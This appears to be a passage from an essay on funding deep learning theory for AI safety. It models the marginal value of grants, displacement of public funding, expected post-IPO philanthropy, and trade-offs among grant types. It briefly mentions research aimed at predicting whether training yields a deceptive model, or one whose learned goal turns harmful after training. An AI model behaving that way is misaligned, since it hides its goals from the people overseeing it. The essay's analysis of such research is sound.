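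The result doesn't depend on researchers choosing problems perfectly. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they work on every problem at once, with 100 problems that each cost 5 percent more than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of spending, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would make it fall by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

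The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and it is weakest at the very beginning and end of a field. Both are concerns here, because a theory that let developers predict whether training will produce a deceptive model might be worth more than a hundred papers on grokking, and safety-motivated work on the subject is only a few years old. The logarithm is a reasonable default for a funder who knows little about the field's structure, but it isn't based on evidence about deep learning theory.

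### The value of the next dollar

Let S be safety-motivated money, M mainstream money, and r the fraction of a safety dollar that a mainstream dollar is worth for safety purposes. Useful spending is then S + rM. If value is k times the logarithm of useful spending, the next safety dollar is worth

k ÷ (S + rM)

The constant k depends on how much the whole problem matters, and it cancels out when comparing two situations in the same field.

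If S = 12 and M = 100, in millions, useful spending is 12 + 10 = 22 when r is 0.1 and 12 + 50 = 62 when r is 0.5. With funding unchanged, raising the judged relevance of mainstream theory, r, from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore cuts the value of the next dollar to 22/62 of what it was, a fall of almost two-thirds.

With the current estimates, S = 24 and M = 50, the same change in r cuts the value by about 40 percent. The effect is smaller because safety money is now a larger part of the total.

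Without Resolution, safety philanthropy would be about $11 million a year, including Timaeus's older grants. Under the formula, Resolution's arrival lowers the value of other funders' next dollar by 45 percent if r is 0.1. If r is 0.5, the fall is only 27 percent, because useful mainstream research had already made the field fairly crowded.

With 30 safety-funded researchers, 900 mainstream theorists and an r of 0.1, mainstream theorists supply three-quarters of the useful effort measured by headcount, but only 17 percent measured in money. In the headcount estimate, raising r to 0.5 cuts the value of one more person by 75 percent. Headcount is probably the better measure for pure theory, because safety organisations pay much more per researcher. A funder who looks only at money will overestimate how neglected the subject is.

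Company spending fits into the formula in the same way, whatever its motive. If a tenth of the middle estimate of $400 million produces published results that help with safety, that adds $40 million to useful spending. With r at 0.1, the value of the next dollar then falls by nearly 60 percent.

Nobody has measured r. One way would be to take a random sample of NSF-funded theory papers and ask safety researchers, without naming the funder, how much they would have paid for each result. An easier way is to check how often papers from Timaeus, Simplex and UK AISI's grantees cite recent mainstream theory. Citations are a poor measure of usefulness, but they would help distinguish an r of 0.05 from an r of 0.5.

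A single value of r also hides a lot of variation. A theorem about why large networks prefer simple functions could be nearly as useful to a safety researcher as to anyone else, while a proof that a particular algorithm converges slightly faster is probably useless for safety. The relevant r for a specific grant is the one for the question it would fund.

### Where the formula could mislead

The first dollars can't be the most valuable, as a logarithm implies, in a field that needs several specialists in the same building before it can make progress. Resolution justifies its size partly on these grounds. It wants a "critical mass" of researchers from different areas who talk to each other constantly, because AI companies already work with fast feedback and far more resources. As a hypothetical example, if a team's output grew with the number of people to the power of 1.5, one team of 20 would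 produce 41 percent more than two teams of 10, and a funder should concentrate its money instead of spreading it.

80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely inside an organisation than across a whole problem area, which seems right. Increasing returns are a reason to finish building a good organisation, but they don't show that the whole field is still short of some threshold. However, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay from the effective altruism community, suggests that diminishing returns may be less common than people usually assume. The EA Forum's reference page *Neglectedness* also lists an essay by Saulius Šimčikas called "A cause can be too neglected".

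MATS Research found a shortage of senior researchers, so money may also stop being the limit on research. If a field has ten supervisors who can each take on four people, paying a forty-first person's salary adds almost nothing, though the formula would still give it a positive value. In that case, the best grant is one that produces another supervisor or brings one in from another field.

Academic research is slow, and safety funders may not have long. A funder can account for the delay by estimating the chance that each further year makes the result useless, for example because companies have already built the systems it was meant to make safe. At 20 percent a year, a result that arrives three years later keeps about half its value (0.8³ = 0.51). Universities could still be the better choice, since a person-year there costs perhaps a fifth as much as at Resolution. The yearly chance would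 have to be above 40 percent for a three-year delay to cancel out that difference. This assumes that the two researchers are equally productive, which is doubtful when one is a first-year student.

The formula also counts all useful theory as a benefit. But theory can make AI systems more capable, which a safety funder may consider harmful. A safety grant that led to a discovery like Greg Yang's method for choosing learning rates could shorten the time available for safety research.

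How much this matters depends on what else is speeding AI up. Anthropic alone probably spent more than $14 billion on research computing in 2026. If capability research also has logarithmic returns, adding $1 million to a total that large makes very little difference, while the same amount adds several percent to useful safety spending. That argument works for typical grants but not for a rare idea that makes all training cheaper, because its benefit grows with the companies' budgets. A funder can reduce the risk by favoring questions about what a model has learned over questions about how to train it faster.

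Economists have struggled to estimate returns to research precisely, even in fields with much better data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of their methods, describes studies that measure inputs in dollars or full-time researchers, and outputs in patents or productivity growth. A theorem about generalization would not show up in either output measure. The formula is most useful for showing which disagreements matter, and the disagreement about r clearly does.

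### Does new funding displace old funding?

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compares scientists who narrowly won a standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, with others who narrowly missed. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. The economists think the effect was small because many of the unsuccessful applicants turned to other funders.

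Other evidence suggests that research funding attracts more funding. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimates that a 1 percent rise in federal research funding at American universities goes with a rise of about 0.4 percent in funding from nonprofits. The two results are compatible because one compares individual scientists and the other compares whole fields within universities. A new grant may do little for a scientist who had other options while helping a department attract more funders.

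Both studies cover government money, most of which went to fields much larger than deep learning theory. They are only a rough guide to what happens when a philanthropist funds a mathematician, especially now that NSF awards have fallen.

The displaced money can still have value for safety. Suppose a safety funder gives $1 million to a project that would otherwise have received $500,000 from NSF, so the project gains $500,000. If NSF gives the $500,000 it saves to another theorist and r is 0.3, that adds the equivalent of $150,000 in safety money, for a total of $650,000.

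Hiring can displace research too. When a safety organisation recruits a professor who was already working full-time on theory, the safety side gains one person and the mainstream side loses one, so the net gain is 1 − r. With r at 0.5, two such hires add the equivalent of one researcher. The students whom that professor would have supervised also lose out, and some of them would have become the senior people who are now scarce.

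### Money that may arrive after the AI companies' listings

S could change a great deal over the next few years. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its founders, its staff and the company have promised large donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains why little of this money is available yet. The values below use the closing share price of $87.64 on 23 November.

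| Source | Value on paper | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70B | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' pledges | $118B | Partly from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The first two rows rise or fall by about $16 billion for every $10 change in the share price. In October, Sataua (2026) estimated that the founders' pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price.

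The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom. Employees' shares are a more reliable source because many staff have already pledged theirs under a formal programme, in which Anthropic gives up to three shares for each one pledged. But some of those gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction and have no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

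The Public Benefit Fund is unlikely to pay for much deep learning theory, and any it did support would probably be incidental. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that research on safety and interpretability stays inside the company because it also has commercial value. The fund is for other giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, and Anthropic's main example is workers who lose out because of AI.

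OpenAI's nonprofit foundation is another possible source of funding. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the foundation's 26 percent stake in the company at about $130 billion. The value of the stake is not the amount available for grants, and OpenAI had not listed its shares when Olson wrote.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on both companies going public. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, mentions a similar estimate of at least $37 billion. Most of this money will surely go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard also quotes Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy saying that "deploying philanthropic capital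 is hard".

If 5 percent of the $40 billion went to AI safety and 2 percent of that went to deep learning science, the field would gain $40 million a year. With r at 0.3, useful spending would rise from $39 million to $79 million, and the value of the next dollar would halve. A funder who believes this forecast has a good reason to fund deep learning science now instead of saving the money for 2028. The best early grants would also help the field absorb the later money, for example by training people who can supervise others.

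That reasoning depends on the money arriving. A funder that gives away its reserves in 2026 could leave its grantees with nothing in 2028 if share prices fall or the founders choose other causes. It makes sense to bring forward one-off spending, such as computing power and fellowships, but not to start an organisation that will need the new donors to survive.

### Four ways to spend the next $1 million

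The table uses the costs per researcher and per GPU-hour from the earlier estimates.

| Use | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|
| Topping up mainstream theorists | 7 postdoc-years |
| Funding questions they skip | About 5 postdoc-years, if changing topic costs half as much again |
| Building a separate organisation | 1.3 person-years at Resolution's estimated cost |
| Buying computing power | 400,000 GPU-hours |

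**Topping up mainstream theorists** looks cheapest, but much of the money may achieve nothing for safety. If r is 0.3 and 30 percent of the work would have happened anyway, seven postdoc-years are worth only about 1.5 years of safety research. A grant adds more when a good group has just lost its funding, because almost none of the work would then have happened anyway. The best candidates are theorists with a high r who lost NSF money in 2025 or 2026 and would otherwise have to let a trained postdoc go. A short bridging grant is enough to keep the postdoc. The funder should also ask what other applications are pending, since a later NSF award could cancel most of the grant's benefit.

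**Funding questions that mainstream theorists skip** avoids most of the displacement. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* is the title of one essay on neglectedness, and the same is true of questions within a field. Many theorists study why networks generalize on average, but far fewer ask whether a network that behaves well in training could have learned a goal that leads to harm later, because that question is hard to state precisely and doesn't lead to an easy conference paper.

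However, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of American medical research grants, found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. The table therefore assumes a premium of 50 percent. If 10 percent of the work would have happened anyway and all of it is useful for safety, $1 million buys the equivalent of 4.4 postdoc-years of safety research, almost three times as much as topping up. The approach works best when someone at the funder can write down a question that a mathematician would recognise as a real problem. Yonatan Kahn's Alignment Project award, with its simulated physics data, is a good example. Without a precise question, researchers may relabel their existing work.

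A funder can also try to raise r directly, by making mainstream theory more useful for safety. If M is $50 million, raising r by two percentage points is worth as much as $1 million of new safety research. Publishing a well-chosen set of open problems, or a collection of models saved throughout training, might do that for less than $1 million, though it is hard to know in advance which problems or models theorists will use.

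**Building a separate organisation** costs the most per person. On the assumptions above, its researchers need to be more than three times as productive as a university postdoc to be better value than a grant for skipped questions. That is possible, because Resolution's cost includes computing and senior salaries, and its staff don't teach or write grant applications. A separate organisation is best for work that needs many specialists at once, results within a year or two, or engineers whom universities can't afford.

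It also needs a leader who isn't already running something similar. Another organisation with Resolution's aims would compete with Resolution for the same people. The next $1 million would probably do more at a small group with a different approach, such as Simplex, unless Resolution can show that it has excellent candidates and no money to hire them. That seems unlikely for now, because Resolution has $52 million of conditional funding tied partly to hiring.

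**Buying computing power** isn't limited by the shortage of supervisors. The 400,000 GPU-hours would cover about 48 training runs of a model with 10 billion parameters, or 4,800 runs with 1 billion. An ordinary academic can do about two of the larger runs a year. The money is best spent on a team that has a good question, has seen an effect in small models, and needs to know whether it persists in larger ones. Universities and science agencies already pay the team's salaries, so one dollar of computing can redirect several dollars of mainstream research.

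Computing power is worth much less to a group that can't keep the chips in use, or to one whose question requires a commercial model's private training data. A grant to pure mathematicians should let them buy access to AI models instead. Computing credits also lose value as chips get cheaper, so a funder should buy them for a planned experiment rather than as a reserve.

For most safety funders in late 2026, grants for skipped questions with computing money attached look like the best default. The strongest reason to choose differently would be evidence about r, the usefulness of mainstream theory for safety relative to dedicated work. If r is one half, topping up the same 7 postdoc-years would be worth about 2.6 years of safety research instead of 1.5. That is still less than the default's 4.4, but a bridging grant with no displacement would be worth about 3.7, which is close enough that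 funders should choose based on the quality of the individual researcher.
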